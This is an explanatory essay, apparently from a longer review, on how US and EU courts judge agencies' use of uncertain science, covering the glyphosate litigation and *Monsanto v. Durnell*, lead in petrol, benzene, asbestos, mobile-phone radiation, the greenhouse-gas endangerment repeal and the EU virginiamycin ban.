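|---|---|---|
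| Dewayne Johnson, school groundskeeper (2018) | $289 million | $20.5 million |
| Edwin Hardeman, homeowner (2019) | $80 million | $25 million |
| Alva and Alberta Pilliod, married couple (2019) | $2.055 billion | $87 million |

Punitive damages against Monsanto made up most of the money, at $250 million for Johnson, $75 million for Hardeman and $2 billion for the Pilliods. The US Constitution limits how far punitive damages may exceed the compensation for the injury, and most of the reductions were made because of that limit. The judges did not overturn any finding that Roundup had contributed to the illness.

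Hardeman's trial is the most informative about the science because Chhabria split it in two. The jury decided whether Roundup had caused Hardeman's cancer before it heard about Monsanto's conduct, so anger at the company can't explain that verdict. Hardeman had used Roundup for more than 25 years, but he had also had hepatitis C, which can cause NHL. The jurors still found that Roundup had been a substantial factor in his cancer. They had to decide only which side's evidence about one man was more convincing, not whether most scientists agreed. Other juries weighed similar testimony differently, and Monsanto won two California trials in 2021. By then Bayer had agreed to pay around $10 billion to settle most of the existing claims.

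The lawsuits also exposed internal emails suggesting that Monsanto employees had helped write scientific papers published under only other people's names. One was a review that Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published in 2000, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Researchers and officials cited it for decades before the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted it in November 2025. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that campaigns against glyphosate, describes a similar problem with papers criticizing IARC in another journal. That journal's publisher issued an "Expression of Concern" over undisclosed company involvement but refused to retract the papers.

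EPA says the retraction does not affect its assessment because it examines individual studies and does not rely directly on review articles. This is a fair answer about the data, since ghostwriting a review does not change the results of the studies it covers. But the emails were relevant to punitive damages, which depend on how the company behaved. They also give outsiders a reason to worry about the company's unpublished studies, which outsiders usually cannot check.

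### EPA loses on its own guidelines

In 2020, EPA repeated its finding that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer. The finding was part of an interim decision in a review that the law requires every 15 years. Environmental and farmworker groups challenged the decision in the Ninth Circuit. The judges had to decide only whether EPA's finding passed the lenient substantial-evidence test, not whether glyphosate causes cancer.

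In June 2022 Judge Michelle Friedland wrote for the Ninth Circuit that substantial evidence did not support EPA's finding that glyphosate was "not likely to be carcinogenic". EPA had said that the human studies did not allow a conclusion about non-Hodgkin lymphoma either way, yet its guidelines reserve that category for cases in which the data are strong enough to show no basis for concern. The guidelines also say that a significant result on either a trend test or a pairwise test is enough to reject chance as the explanation, but EPA had used the pairwise tests to discount the trends. Some members of EPA's own scientific panel had made similar criticisms in 2016.

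The court vacated the part of the decision on human health, and EPA withdrew the rest that September. The agency said the withdrawal did not mean its scientific findings were wrong, which is correct, because an agency can reach a true conclusion by a method its rules forbid. The court left the registration in place, so Roundup stayed on sale with the same label.

Another Ninth Circuit case concerned cancer warnings for glyphosate. California requires these warnings for chemicals on a state list, and glyphosate was on it because of IARC's classification. Growers and manufacturers objected that the state was forcing them to publish a claim they thought false. The court ruled for them in 2023. Under the First Amendment, a state can require this kind of warning more easily when it is factual and uncontroversial, and the disagreement among experts counted against this one. In Chhabria's courtroom,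 that disagreement had been a reason to let the plaintiffs' experts testify.

In the European Union, the European Chemicals Agency assessed glyphosate's hazards in 2022 and concluded that classifying it as a carcinogen was not justified. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assessed the risks of actual use and reported no critical areas of concern in July 2023, although it listed gaps in the data, including on one impurity and on consumers' diets. The member states could not reach the required majority to renew or refuse approval, so the European Commission had to decide, and it renewed the approval for ten years. Henderson (2026), in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*, reports that on 8 September 2026 the chemicals agency's committee again concluded that a cancer classification was not justified.

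### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

John Durnell used Roundup in Missouri for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him of the cancer risk. Monsanto argued that federal law preempted the state law he sued under. Most courts had rejected this argument in other Roundup cases, but one federal appeals court had accepted it.

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), Justice Brett Kavanaugh held for a 7–2 majority that this clause barred Durnell's claim. His argument has three steps:

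1. A jury that holds a company liable for omitting a warning imposes a state labelling requirement, as both sides accepted.
2. EPA may approve a label only after deciding that it contains every necessary health warning, and the manufacturer must then use that label until EPA approves or orders a change.
3. The approved Roundup label has no cancer warning, so a state duty to add one is an additional and different requirement.

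Kavanaugh relied on a 2008 decision about medical devices, in which the Court treated the FDA's approval as a federal requirement under a nearly identical clause. He also thought it unfair to hold a company liable for using the label the government told it to use. If new evidence emerges, he said, manufacturers must report it, EPA can demand a new label, and anyone can petition the agency and challenge its response in court.

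Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, disagreed about what the federal requirement is. FIFRA makes it illegal to sell a "misbranded" pesticide, which includes one whose label lacks a necessary health warning. Missouri law also requires adequate warnings, so in Jackson's view the state was enforcing the same duty as Congress, and the Court had held in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005) that FIFRA allows states to do that. Under FIFRA, registration is also never a defence to an offence under the Act and is only preliminary evidence that a label complies. Jackson argued that if an approved label can still be illegal, the approval can't settle what the law requires.

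Jackson gave an example involving Roundup itself. In 1999 EPA approved a label for a ready-to-use version that didn't warn the container might leak. The agency later found that the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions, and it fined Monsanto for misbranding. Kavanaugh had called it "highly doubtful" that EPA would bring such a case over a label it had approved. She also listed six times EPA had let manufacturers add state cancer warnings as minor changes, without prior approval.

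The leak case is strong evidence that approval does not settle whether a label is lawful. The majority's best reply is that Jackson compares the two laws at too general a level. Almost every state requires "adequate" warnings, so on her reading juries in different states could demand different warnings, and a clause that Congress headed "Uniformity" would do little. Jackson answers that the clause still stops states from contradicting specific federal wording, such as the rule on when a label must say "CAUTION". Both readings of this badly drafted statute are reasonable, and the justices did not divide along the usual ideological lines.

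Neither reading depends on whether glyphosate causes cancer. Kavanaugh listed EPA's findings and the foreign regulators who agree, but his argument would hold even if they were all mistaken, because EPA would still have approved the label. He also cited the Ninth Circuit's 2022 ruling against EPA's cancer finding, which did not change the result. Jackson did not argue that the jury was right about Durnell's illness. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026) accurately described the central issue as who decides what a label should contain.

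Moving the decision from juries to EPA also changes what a critic of glyphosate has to prove. Durnell had to persuade a jury that his claim was more likely true than not. Someone who wants a warning now must persuade EPA, or convince a court that the agency had no adequate basis for refusing. Critics convinced a court in the 2022 case, but they got neither a warning nor any money. After the ruling, FIFRA still lets states regulate the sale of pesticides, so Missouri could ban Roundup even though its juries cannot require a warning on the label.

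*Durnell* may also benefit other industries. In *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, Hjelmaas points out that several federal laws on food and consumer products contain similar clauses, and expects companies to cite the decision in cases under those laws.

### The settlement and EPA's next assessment

After the ruling, plaintiffs may still allege defective design, negligent testing, fraud or breach of warranty, depending on the state, according to the National Law Review. Such claims are not easy to win. Martin (2026), in *Roundup Settlement Gains Court Approval*, relays Bayer's report that plaintiffs in a recent trial failed to prove defective design, fraud or negligence.

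Most people with NHL who used Roundup will probably rely on a settlement instead. Judge Timothy Boyer of St. Louis approved it on 20 November 2026 (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*). Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades, including $600 million for lawyers. The deal covers people exposed before 17 February 2026, even if they fall ill years from now. Average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used the product, their age at diagnosis and how sick they are. Some plaintiffs' lawyers call this too little, but *Durnell* had made it more likely that their clients would get nothing without a settlement. Bayer still denies that Roundup causes cancer, and opponents can appeal the approval.

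The scientific dispute continues inside the US government. In late 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services asked the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) to review the cancer evidence. The department's head, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had been one of Dewayne Johnson's lawyers. NIEHS researchers posted three papers in November 2026. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) reports that the papers found strong evidence of a link in animals, and that human studies were somewhat inconsistent but showed positive associations with cancers such as NHL. Health Nerd's *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026) replies that the papers contain no new data and that the existing data show little sign of a link.

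In both accounts, the researchers reviewed old studies. The press release overstates the findings by saying they "mirrored" IARC's classification, because the team had dropped the step that would have produced a classification. According to NIEHS's *Protocol Development*, the researchers first planned to draw formal conclusions about the strength of the evidence, then decided to leave them out of their papers.

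EPA is redoing the assessment that the Ninth Circuit rejected. It will consider research published since 2017, including a 2025 study by Italy's Ramazzini Institute. The institute reported leukemia and other tumours in rats exposed from before birth, some at the dose the EU treats as an acceptable daily intake. The rats received either pure glyphosate or one of two commercial products, so the study also bears on the old question about the products' other ingredients. *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) reports that the new assessment will cover commercial formulations, and that EPA will exchange research with Kennedy's department but keep sole authority over the decision.

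In August 2026, EPA said it expected to finish its glyphosate review in late 2026. A month later, Neeley's report put completion in early 2027. If the agency decides that glyphosate needs a cancer warning, it can require one on every label in the country. If it again finds that glyphosate is "not likely" to cause cancer, courts would review that finding only if someone challenged it, and judges would again ask whether EPA had followed its guidelines.

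## Lead, benzene and the proof demanded of US agencies

EPA lost the 2022 glyphosate case because it had not followed its own guidelines. An agency that wants to restrict a product must also satisfy the statute that authorizes it to act, and some statutes require much more proof than others. American lawyers still rely on the rulings from two 1970s disputes, over lead in petrol and benzene in factories.

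### Lead in petrol

Refiners began adding lead compounds to petrol in 1923 because they raise its octane rating, which allows more efficient engines. By the mid-1970s about 90 percent of American petrol contained them, and car exhaust accounted for about 90 percent of the lead in the air. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let EPA control or ban a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. The industry sued, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set the rule aside. The full court reinstated it by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

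Experts agreed that large doses of lead are poisonous, but they disagreed about whether lead from petrol made much difference, because people also absorb lead from food and some children eat flaking paint. EPA treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning level, although doctors usually saw symptoms only at 80 or more. The agency reasoned from an old experiment in which a volunteer reached 40 after swallowing 600 micrograms of lead a day and absorbing about 60 of them. An ordinary diet could supply half of the absorbed amount. Air in parts of several large cities contained 5 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, which could supply the other half, since a person who breathes 20 cubic metres a day and absorbs 30 percent of the lead takes in 30 micrograms.

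Studies of the public were harder to interpret. Researchers found a consistent relationship between lead in air and lead in blood within cities but not across them. EPA trusted the within-city result because diets vary less among neighbours. The industry preferred a seven-city study in which very few adults had blood lead above 40 micrograms, but EPA thought it was badly designed. Two small laboratory experiments that accounted for diet produced results close to EPA's calculation. The agency also suspected that toddlers were swallowing leaded street dust, but presented this only as a hypothesis.

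The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, or at least proof that harm was probable. Judge J. Skelly Wright rejected both readings because a hurricane can endanger a town without damaging it. He said danger combines probability with severity, so a "lesser risk of a greater harm" may justify action, as may a greater risk of a lesser harm. This is much the same idea as the error-cost formula.

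Wright relied on a 1975 case about a mining company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. Breathing asbestos was known to cause cancer, but nobody had shown that swallowing it does, and a court-sponsored study had found no fibres in the bodies of long-time residents. The appeals court still ordered the company to stop because of a "reasonable medical concern" about a very serious disease, but gave it a reasonable time to comply because the risk was uncertain.

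Wright also allowed EPA to rely on the "inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies" rather than one decisive study. Justice Stevens and Chief Judge Lynch later wanted judges to treat expert witnesses the same way. Wright rejected the argument that lead from petrol had to be dangerous by itself. Measuring only petrol's share, he wrote, would be like asking what harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone attempting suicide. If food and air each contributed 30 micrograms to a person's blood, neither amount would be alarming alone, but together they would bring the level to 60.

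The ruling does not allow an agency to act on "hunches or wild guesses", nor does it require an agency to act. Wright asked only whether EPA's decision had a rational basis, and he conceded that the court might well have upheld a decision not to regulate leaded petrol. *Ethyl* therefore gives discretion to whoever runs the agency, whether or not they favour caution.

EPA turned out to be right about lead, though its warning level was much too high. The average American's blood lead fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, as leaded petrol and lead-soldered food cans disappeared. US health officials now recommend follow-up for a child at 3.5 micrograms, less than a tenth of EPA's old warning level. In 1977 Congress endorsed Wright's approach by changing the Clean Air Act's wording to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger".

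### Benzene and "significant risk"

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, tried to be equally cautious about benzene and lost in court. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Researchers had good evidence that heavy exposure causes leukemia but very little about exposure at or below 10 parts per million. Only one study, by the Dow Chemical Company, suggested a danger at those levels. Dow found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers when it expected 0.2, a result that chance would produce only about 0.1 percent of the time. But all three workers had probably handled other suspect chemicals in earlier jobs, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers with much heavier benzene exposure.

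OSHA based its rule on a general policy rather than on that study. The policy was to assume that a carcinogen has no safe level unless someone proves otherwise, and then to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve and afford. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down five to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. No opinion had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion, which three justices joined, but one of them, Lewis Powell, did not join its passages on the burden of proof.

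The statute authorises standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. Stevens reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, since driving carries risks but few people call it unsafe. OSHA must therefore find that workers face a "significant risk" before it sets a standard. Otherwise it could regulate thousands of suspected carcinogens at enormous cost and with very little benefit. Refineries that made benzene, for instance, would have had to spend about $82,000 for each worker the new limit protected. OSHA had made companies prove that a safe level existed, but Stevens put the burden on OSHA to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million "more likely than not" posed a significant risk.

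He gave two illustrations of what "significant" means. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. A one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour will be fatal might well be, and he left everything in between to the agency. The first risk is for a single drink and the second is for habitual exposure, so the two can't be compared directly, even though one figure is a million times the other. Someone who took ten such drinks a day for 70 years would run a total risk of about 1 in 3,900, roughly a quarter of the risk from the vapour.

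OSHA could perhaps have defended its rule with an industry witness's estimate that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that would be at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half the one-in-1,000 risk Stevens gave as an example of one worth acting on. But OSHA rejected the estimate and said that nobody could calculate the benefits precisely.

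Stevens insisted that his requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA did not need scientific certainty. The agency could choose cautious assumptions, even at the risk of overprotecting workers, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. An agency can therefore adopt a minority view, but Stevens didn't say how small the minority could be or what makes it reputable. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

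H2O, an open legal casebook, notes that OSHA tried to make all its later rules conform to Stevens's language. In 1987 the agency issued the limit of 1 part per million again. This time it estimated that a working life of exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, nearly 200 times the industry witness's figure. If that estimate is anywhere near right, workers died because of the nine-year delay.

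### The same weak evidence under both rulings

Suppose a solvent causes cancer at high doses, and 50,000 workers breathe it at low doses that nobody has studied properly. Most toxicologists think the low doses are harmless. A respected minority thinks harm falls in proportion to dose, which would mean a lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000, or 50 deaths.

| What the agency relies on | *Ethyl* | The Benzene case |
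|---|---|---|
| Nobody has proved a safe level | Probably not enough | Not enough |
| Several inconclusive studies suggest harm, but there is no estimate of the risk | Enough, with a rational explanation | Enough only if the agency can explain why the risk is significant |
| The minority's method gives a risk of 1 in 1,000 | Enough | Probably enough |

The agency can win under either ruling, but after the Benzene case it must also adopt the minority's method openly, estimate the size of the risk and explain why a risk of that size matters.

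The case is harder if the agency itself gives the minority only a 10 percent chance of being right. Stevens's opinion could mean that the agency loses, because the danger is probably not real. It could also mean that the agency may treat a 10 percent chance of a 1-in-1,000 risk as a 1-in-10,000 risk and try to show that this is significant. The second reading seems better, because the first would make his allowance for minority science almost useless. An agency that had to show a theory was probably true could rarely rely on one that most of the field rejects.

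Requiring an estimate works better for chemicals than for some other dangers. Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) points out that this requirement would cause problems for aspects of climate change that are hard to quantify, such as its economic effects.

### Asbestos and the cost of a ban

Even overwhelming evidence of harm may not be enough to uphold a rule if the statute also limits the agency's choice of remedy. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned almost all asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. No serious expert doubted that asbestos causes cancer. But the Act allowed EPA to act only against an "unreasonable risk" and required it to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit appeals court, which had also rejected the benzene rule, threw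 out most of the ban.

EPA had estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. The judges looked at individual products and found that some bans would cost far more, including $43 million to $76 million per life saved for asbestos pipe. The court also faulted EPA for comparing a ban mainly with doing nothing. It said EPA should have started with milder measures, such as warning labels, and calculated the costs and benefits of each step up to a ban. EPA also had not properly examined the substitutes, even though plastic pipe raised its own cancer concerns and cars with asbestos-free brakes might take longer to stop.

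The court's objection about substitutes was reasonable, because a ban protects nobody if it replaces one carcinogen with another. Its demand that EPA analyse every milder option was more damaging, because opponents could defeat a rule by naming an alternative that EPA had not costed. EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that part of the Act for the next 25 years.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016. EPA must now ignore costs when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and consider them only when it chooses a restriction. Congress also removed the requirement that the restriction be the "least burdensome" one. Manufacturers could once sell a new chemical if EPA did nothing within a set period, but now they must wait for the agency to make a finding about its safety. In 2024 EPA used the new law to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies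 still imported, and gave some factories up to 12 years to stop using it.

### How closely courts check the choice between experts

Once the statute's test is clear, a court has to decide how far to trust the agency's scientific judgment. The leading case on that question is *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent underground storage of nuclear waste would release no radioactivity, although no such storage existed. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

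The deference that had protected a pessimistic agency in *Ethyl* here protected an optimistic one. In the Commission's favor, it had openly discussed the uncertainties and deliberately overstated other releases in the same estimates. But the United States still has no permanent store for used reactor fuel, so nobody has been able to test the prediction.

Agencies must give reasons for their decisions even when courts defer to their expertise. In June 1983 the Supreme Court held, in a case about car airbags and seat belts, that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how they support its decision. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) failed this test in *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC* (2021). The FCC had set limits on radiation from mobile phones and masts in 1996, mainly to prevent it from heating body tissue. In 2013 it asked whether the limits needed changing, and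 it received many studies that reported harm at lower levels, including effects on memory, sleep and reproduction. In 2019 it closed the inquiry and kept the limits.

The D.C. Circuit ruled against the FCC by two votes to one. The FCC had relied on FDA statements that the evidence did not justify changing the limits, but neither agency had explained why. The FCC had also not dealt properly with the evidence on children, long-term exposure or the spread of wireless devices since 1996. The court upheld the FCC's conclusion on cancer because the agency had discussed the main studies and said why they did not persuade it. The court took no side in the scientific debate and left the limits in force while the FCC reconsidered.

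Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the FCC was entitled to trust the FDA. Her view has practical appeal, since telecommunications officials are not biologists, but a court has no reasoning to review if one agency may adopt another's bare conclusion. The remedy was mild, since the FCC could have kept the same limits if it had explained why the contrary studies were weak.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide the meaning themselves, though Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that they must still defer to agencies on facts and policy. Judges hearing *Ethyl* today would not give EPA's reading of "will endanger" the "great deference" that Wright gave it, although Wright also thought it was the natural meaning of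 the words. They would still defer to EPA's choice among the blood studies.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a basin in Utah. The D.C. Circuit had faulted the government's environmental study for neglecting the effects of drilling the oil and refining it elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects and that courts should give them substantial deference on how detailed a study should be. Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeated O'Connor's phrase from *Baltimore Gas*. The decision interprets a law that requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not tell them what to decide, so it should not protect an agency that ignores evidence of a danger Congress has told it to prevent.

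### The climate panel

All of these rules matter in the largest current dispute over agency science, which concerns EPA's "endangerment finding" for greenhouse gases. In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that these gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. In 2009 EPA found that they "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" public health and welfare, the wording Congress adopted after *Ethyl*. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012, and it became the legal basis for EPA's limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles.

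In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers who dispute much of mainstream climate science to write a review. They included the atmospheric scientist John Christy and the physicist Steven Koonin. In their report, published that July, they argued that climate models exaggerate warming and that warming will probably do less economic damage than most people believe. At the same time, EPA proposed to repeal the endangerment finding and cited the report extensively. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) report in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* that emails show the panel's job was to supply EPA with a scientific record for the repeal.

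Holding minority views did not in itself disqualify the members. Justice Stevens let agencies rely on reputable minority science, although he was discussing agencies that err on the side of caution and did not say whether one could use such science to justify relaxing a rule. How Wright chose them is harder to defend, because he picked people largely for their stated positions, whereas the selectors for the breast implant panel had excluded anyone who had stated one. The Minnesota Attorney General objected in comments to EPA that Wright had prejudged the outcome.

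US law also requires government advisory committees to have balanced membership and to meet in public. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which sued over the panel, reported that the court had rejected the government's only argument for exempting the panel. EDF has an interest in the case, but a judge later found that the panel had violated transparency law. The Energy Department disbanded the panel. Bloomberg Law's *Green Group Moves to Quash Upcoming Endangerment Rule* (2026) describes how EDF then used the panel's records to ask EPA to withdraw the proposal. Meanwhile, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had reviewed the research and concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009.

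EPA completed the repeal in February 2026 and dropped the panel's report. Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision* quotes a footnote in which EPA says it is not relying on the report "for any aspect of this final action". In *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), EPA says that its head still has concerns about the 2009 science but that the agency is making no new finding on it. EPA argues that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, and that Congress never clearly authorised the agency to regulate in response to global climate change.

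This was probably the safer course in court. If EPA had found that greenhouse gases are harmless, it would have had to answer the National Academies' report, and the FCC lost a case for leaving contrary evidence unanswered. A legal argument avoids that problem but gets no deference, because under *Loper Bright*, which EPA itself cites, judges interpret the statute for themselves. They must also take account of *Massachusetts v. EPA*. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), an analysis by Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), adds that Congress has never rejected the authority EPA claimed in 2009 and has built on it in later laws. A victory for EPA on the legal argument would also last longer than one based on science. A future administration could reverse a scientific finding by reassessing the evidence, but after a legal ruling it would need a new law from Congress to restore the 2009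 finding.

One of EPA's arguments does depend on science. The agency says that regulating vehicles is futile because even eliminating all greenhouse gases from every American vehicle would change global temperature by less than the measurement's margin of error. Ethyl Corporation made a similar argument when it asked the court to consider lead from petrol in isolation. The cases differ, however, because cars emitted most of the lead in the air, while new American vehicles would account for about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gases by EPA's 2009 estimate. In 2009 EPA had answered the futility argument by saying that every contributor to a global problem must do its part, however small its share.

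The challengers say the panel still influenced EPA's futility claim. In their motion of 29 July, quoted in Menton (2026), *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, they say EPA first based the claim on the panel's draft report, then replaced the report with a new analysis without disclosing its methods and data before the final rule. EPA says its modelling confirmed calculations submitted during the public comment period. If the challengers are right, they lost the chance to criticise the new analysis before the rule became final. That would be a procedural fault, but it would not show that the calculation is wrong.

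The case is before the D.C. Circuit and has moved slowly. The first challengers filed on 18 February 2026. Menton (2026) reports in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* that in April the court set deadlines only for preliminary motions, including one to suspend the repeal. Chemnick (2026) reports in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* that environmental and health groups also challenged EPA's procedure in June. The July motion was for a 30-day pause in the case so that EPA could redo its futility analysis.

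Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects the challengers of stalling until a new president takes office in 2029. Delay also hurts them, because the repeal took effect on 20 April and remains in force unless the court suspends it. As of mid-August, the court had not decided the pending procedural motions or set a timetable for arguments on whether the repeal is lawful, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a website critical of mainstream climate science.

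## Antibiotics in animal feed and the European precautionary principle

In the Benzene case, Justice Stevens required American regulators to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk. The precautionary principle allows European regulators to act on weaker evidence. The EU treaties mention the principle without defining it, so judges have had to decide how much evidence it requires. Their leading decision concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to healthy animals.

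Farmers mixed small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin into feed for more than thirty years because it helped poultry, pigs and calves reach slaughter weight sooner and on less food. Doctors did not use it, but they did use other drugs from the same family, the streptogramins. French doctors prescribed pristinamycin, and a newer drug, Synercid, was about to reach the market. These drugs could become a last resort for hospital patients infected with bacteria that no longer responded to vancomycin, the main treatment.

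Some scientists feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin, and therefore to related antibiotics, and then pass that resistance to bacteria in people. Researchers had found resistant bacteria in treated animals. Both sides in the later lawsuit accepted that nobody had proved that resistance to this family of drugs passed from animals to people.

Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998. Its veterinary laboratory saw no serious risk to public health at the time, because Danish doctors did not use streptogramins, the class of antibiotics that includes virginiamycin, but warned that they might need to later. The European Commission asked its scientific committee on animal nutrition for an opinion. The committee answered in July that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk in Denmark. It shared the worry about resistance but said nobody could assess the risk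 fully without measuring how much resistance passes from livestock to people. It was confident that no danger would appear before researchers had done that work.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin anyway that December, along with three other antibiotics. It left four more on the market and required a review within two years. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

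### The test in *Pfizer*

In *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, rejected Pfizer's challenge. It held that a precautionary measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning one based on conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. The data available to officials when they act must adequately support the existence of a risk, but they do not have to prove that the danger is real or wait for someone to be hurt.

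Officials must obtain a scientific risk assessment from independent experts before they act. The assessment must be as thorough as the circumstances allow. If the data are too thin for a full assessment, officials may still act, provided they know enough to judge whether the risk exceeds the level they are willing to accept.

Choosing that level is a political decision. Officials may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might appear only after a long delay. They are not allowed to aim for zero risk, because nobody can prove that an additive will never do any harm. In the error-cost formula, scientists estimate the probability p, and officials set the threshold by weighing the two kinds of mistake.

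The judges also held that the committee's advice did not bind the Council because, in the court's words, "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." However, Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, stresses that officials who reject a committee's opinion must explain why, and that their explanation must be "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". They can ask the committee for a further opinion or cite other evidence of equal weight. They can also accept the committee's analysis and reject only its conclusion, as the Council had largely done.

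The Council also relied on a new Danish experiment, in which a resistance gene had passed between bacteria in the guts of live rats. The committee had dismissed this study in one sentence, saying it added no new information. The judges held that the sentence was not a scientific opinion because it gave no reasons. They would normally have required a proper opinion on the study, but made an exception because the officials already knew enough to evaluate it.

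The court was even more lenient in a companion case about the antibiotic bacitracin zinc. The Council had banned this drug without any committee opinion on it, according to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), which reprints the court's press release. The judges let the Council rely on what scientists already knew about related antibiotics.

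The committee's best argument was that waiting would be safe. The court answered that resistance is "virtually irreversible", so nobody could undo the damage if the committee was wrong, whereas the Council could lift a mistaken ban. This reasoning is sound if resistance is in fact that hard to reverse.

Forrester and Hanekamp (2006) argue in *Precaution, Science and Jurisprudence* that officials only appear to defer to scientists under this approach and that policy determines their final assessment of the risk. Forrester had represented Pfizer in the case. Part of what they criticize was intentional, because the court meant to let politicians decide how much risk is acceptable. The more serious danger is that politicians will misread the evidence and defend the mistake as a choice about acceptable risk. The duty to give scientific reasons is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if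 judges check the reasons carefully.

### What happened after the ban

Later data supported the first part of the Danish theory. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues tested a common gut bacterium, *Enterococcus faecium*, from Danish chickens. The share of samples resistant to virginiamycin rose from 27 percent in 1995 to 66 percent in 1997 as farmers used more of the drug, then fell to 34 percent by 2000, two years after Denmark banned it. The court's claim about irreversibility was therefore too strong for chickens, although resistance had not disappeared, and it might have been harder to reverse in hospitals.

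The ban cost farmers little. A World Health Organization panel reviewed Denmark's experience after farmers there stopped using any antibiotics to promote growth. It estimated that raising a pig cost about one euro more, an increase of roughly 1 percent, and that chicken farmers had no net cost. More young pigs had diarrhoea, and vets prescribed more antibiotics to treat sick animals. Even so, total antibiotic use on Danish farms in 2001 was less than half its 1994 peak.

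The benefit to people is much less certain. The panel had little direct evidence about human health, partly because doctors rarely used streptogramins. In a draft for the US FDA, *Risk Assessment of Streptogramin Resistance in Enterococcus faecium*, Claycamp and Hooberman (2004) had to assume how much of the resistance in people came from food. They estimated that if a tenth did, the chance that farm use would impair a hospital patient's treatment with Synercid was at most about one in a million per year. If all of it came from food, the risk would be ten times higher.

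The danger to patients was probably small, but a ban that costs one euro per pig does not need to prevent much harm to be worthwhile. The EU banned the remaining growth-promoting antibiotics in 2006. The United States stopped farmers using medically important antibiotics for growth in 2017, though they can still give animals virginiamycin to prevent disease if a vet authorises it.

### Approval before sale

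The Council had to justify its ban on virginiamycin. Under approval systems, like the American one for new drugs, the company must instead prove safety before sale. The *Pfizer* judges described approval systems as one way to apply the precautionary principle.

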